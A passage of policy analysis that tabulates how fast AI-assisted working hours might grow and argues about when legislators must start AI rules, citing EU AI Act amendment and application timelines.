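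| Assumed growth in assisted hours | Time to reach half of all hours | Latest start for a law that takes seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of percentage points each year | More than 30 years | More than 20 years from now |
| Doubling every three years, close to the recent rate | About 9 years | About 2 years from now |
| Doubling every year | About 3 years | About 4 years ago |

"Decades" is therefore one possible answer, but legislators can't safely plan on it. The rewritten claim is:

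> Harms that occur only after AI assists half of US working hours are unlikely before 2029. Legislators can delay rules for those harms only if the rules could take effect in less than three years, and they should review the 2029 estimate every year. This claim doesn't cover fraud, hacking or accidents inside AI companies.

A narrow rule with a short text could wait a while, since the EU took about eight months to amend its AI Act in 2026. The Act's duties for high-risk systems could not wait, because they will have taken more than six years from proposal to first application.
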